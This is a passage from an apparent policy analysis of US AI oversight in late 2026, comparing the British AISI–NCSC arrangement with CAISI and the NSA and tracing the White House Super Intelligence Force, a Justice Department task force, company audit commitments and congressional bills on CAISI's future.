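The two British bodies also divide the reporting. When GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's Zero Energy network, UK AISI published the test results, and an NCSC official told organisations how worried they should be and how quickly to fix flaws. Giving advice this useful required both UK AISI's knowledge of how the model behaved and the NCSC's knowledge of how real networks compare with the simulated one.

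UK AISI's closeness to GCHQ raises the same concern as the NSA's two jobs, because GCHQ also attacks foreign networks as well as protecting British ones. UK AISI has published several embarrassing findings about cyber abilities, which suggests that the ties have not silenced it, but outsiders cannot see what it has withheld. Its success may also be due more to its larger budget than to how it is organised, and nobody knows how CAISI would perform with the same resources and partners.

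The British model still seems the better starting point. A civilian body can ask a security agency for secret tasks, attack data and cleared experts, and can publish whatever does not need to stay secret. A security agency would find it much harder to acquire a civilian body's openness and breadth. For the United States, this would mean that CAISI leads evaluations across subjects and the NSA runs the cyber tests that depend on its secrets. Horizon reports that the NSA's AI Security Center already helps CAISI with evaluations.

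The administration's own framework already involves several officials in each review, so it has not put one agency in charge. Some people in the administration would presumably argue that a threat as urgent as AI hacking needs a single agency in charge. Their worry is reasonable, because shared responsibility can delay decisions.

### From the Super Intelligence Force to December

In October the White House took more control of AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies. The other leaders Trump named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and all of them report to Trump and Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. None of them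 comes from the Commerce Department. The force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

CAISI was meanwhile moving closer to the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the centre. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The request for informal reports to a White House office, which became public in November, was another sign of this shift.

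This could fix the problem that the Mythos decision exposed, because Kratsios and Cairncross have more access to the president than any NIST official does. It also makes independence harder to maintain. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts. If CAISI still published its methods and results, outsiders could at least look for signs of political influence. Reporting informally to the White House while halting publication makes that influence easier to exert and harder to detect.

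On 5 November the Justice Department created a task force to stop foreign states and criminals from compromising American AI technology. The task force will work with Clayton, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its work is closer to threat assessment and law enforcement than to evaluation.

On 3 December, members of the administration's task force met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These commitments rely on the companies' own auditors and boards, and as of November the administration had not explained how it would check that companies kept their promises. Either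 CAISI or the NSA could do some of that checking.

Congress could settle CAISI's position. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing duties into law, making it harder for a president to abolish or sideline the centre. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and either join another Commerce Department office or become a separate agency within the department. The Great American AI Act, as drafted, would move CAISI out of NIST straight away.

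According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with reporting that an American product is dangerous. The Energy Department has supercomputers and weapons experts, but it also has partnerships with AI companies. The Defense Department has military expertise, but moving CAISI there would also bring it closer to the NSA and to the department's dispute with Anthropic. The State Department has diplomatic expertise, which would help arrange joint tests abroad but not run them.

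Neither bill had become law by the start of December. Democrats, who will have majorities in the next Congress, may be more willing to investigate the companies and the administration's dealings with them. Making CAISI permanent would protect it from being closed, but the NSA Director would keep the power to designate models unless Congress or a president also changed the order.
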